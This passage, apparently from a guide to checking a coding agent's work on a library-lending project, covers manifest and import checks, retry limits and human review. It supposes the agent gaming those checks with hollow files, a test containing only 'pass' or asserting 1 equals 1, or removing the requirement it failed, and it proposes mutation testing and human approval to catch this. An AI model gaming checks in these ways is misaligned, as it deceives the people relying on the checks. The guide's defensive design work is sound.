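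Do not move or rename other files. The original request follows.
```

After the agent responds, the software makes another fresh clone and repeats all the checks, because a repair can break something that worked. It sends at most three such messages, since most of the benefit of feedback comes in the first few rounds. If the project still fails, the software gives a person the code, the check results and the session log.

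| Step | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Template | All ten paths exist at the start | The agent deletes or ignores them |
| Write restriction | The agent can't add files elsewhere or alter the checks | Required paths are missing, or code is in the wrong permitted directory |
| Manifest check | A project that passes contains all ten paths | Files are hollow, or imports break the dependency rule |
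| Import check | A project that passes has no forbidden import that the parser can find | A route queries the database, or the program lends one copy twice |
| Targeted message | The agent receives the names of the missing paths | It ignores them or adds hollow files |
| Retry limit | The loop ends | The project is still incomplete |
| Person | Someone decides what happens to a project that keeps failing | The person overlooks a fault |

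Suppose the agent responds to the first message by adding a real migration script and a file called `test_loans.py` whose only test contains just `pass`. The project now has all ten paths and no forbidden imports, and the empty test passes in pytest. The developer could reject tests that contain only `pass`, but the agent could satisfy that rule with a test that checks whether 1 equals 1. A better check is to break the lending service deliberately, for example by making it discard every loan, and rerun the test. A test that borrows and returns a book should then fail.

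A person should also review projects that pass, because none of these checks can reliably detect whether the lending rules are in `src/services`. The reviewer may find that the agent had good reason to depart from the layout. Sharma suggests that an agent could propose a correction to the instruction file when a rule is badly worded. A person should approve any such change to the rules or the manifest, since otherwise the agent could pass the gate by removing the requirement it had failed to meet.
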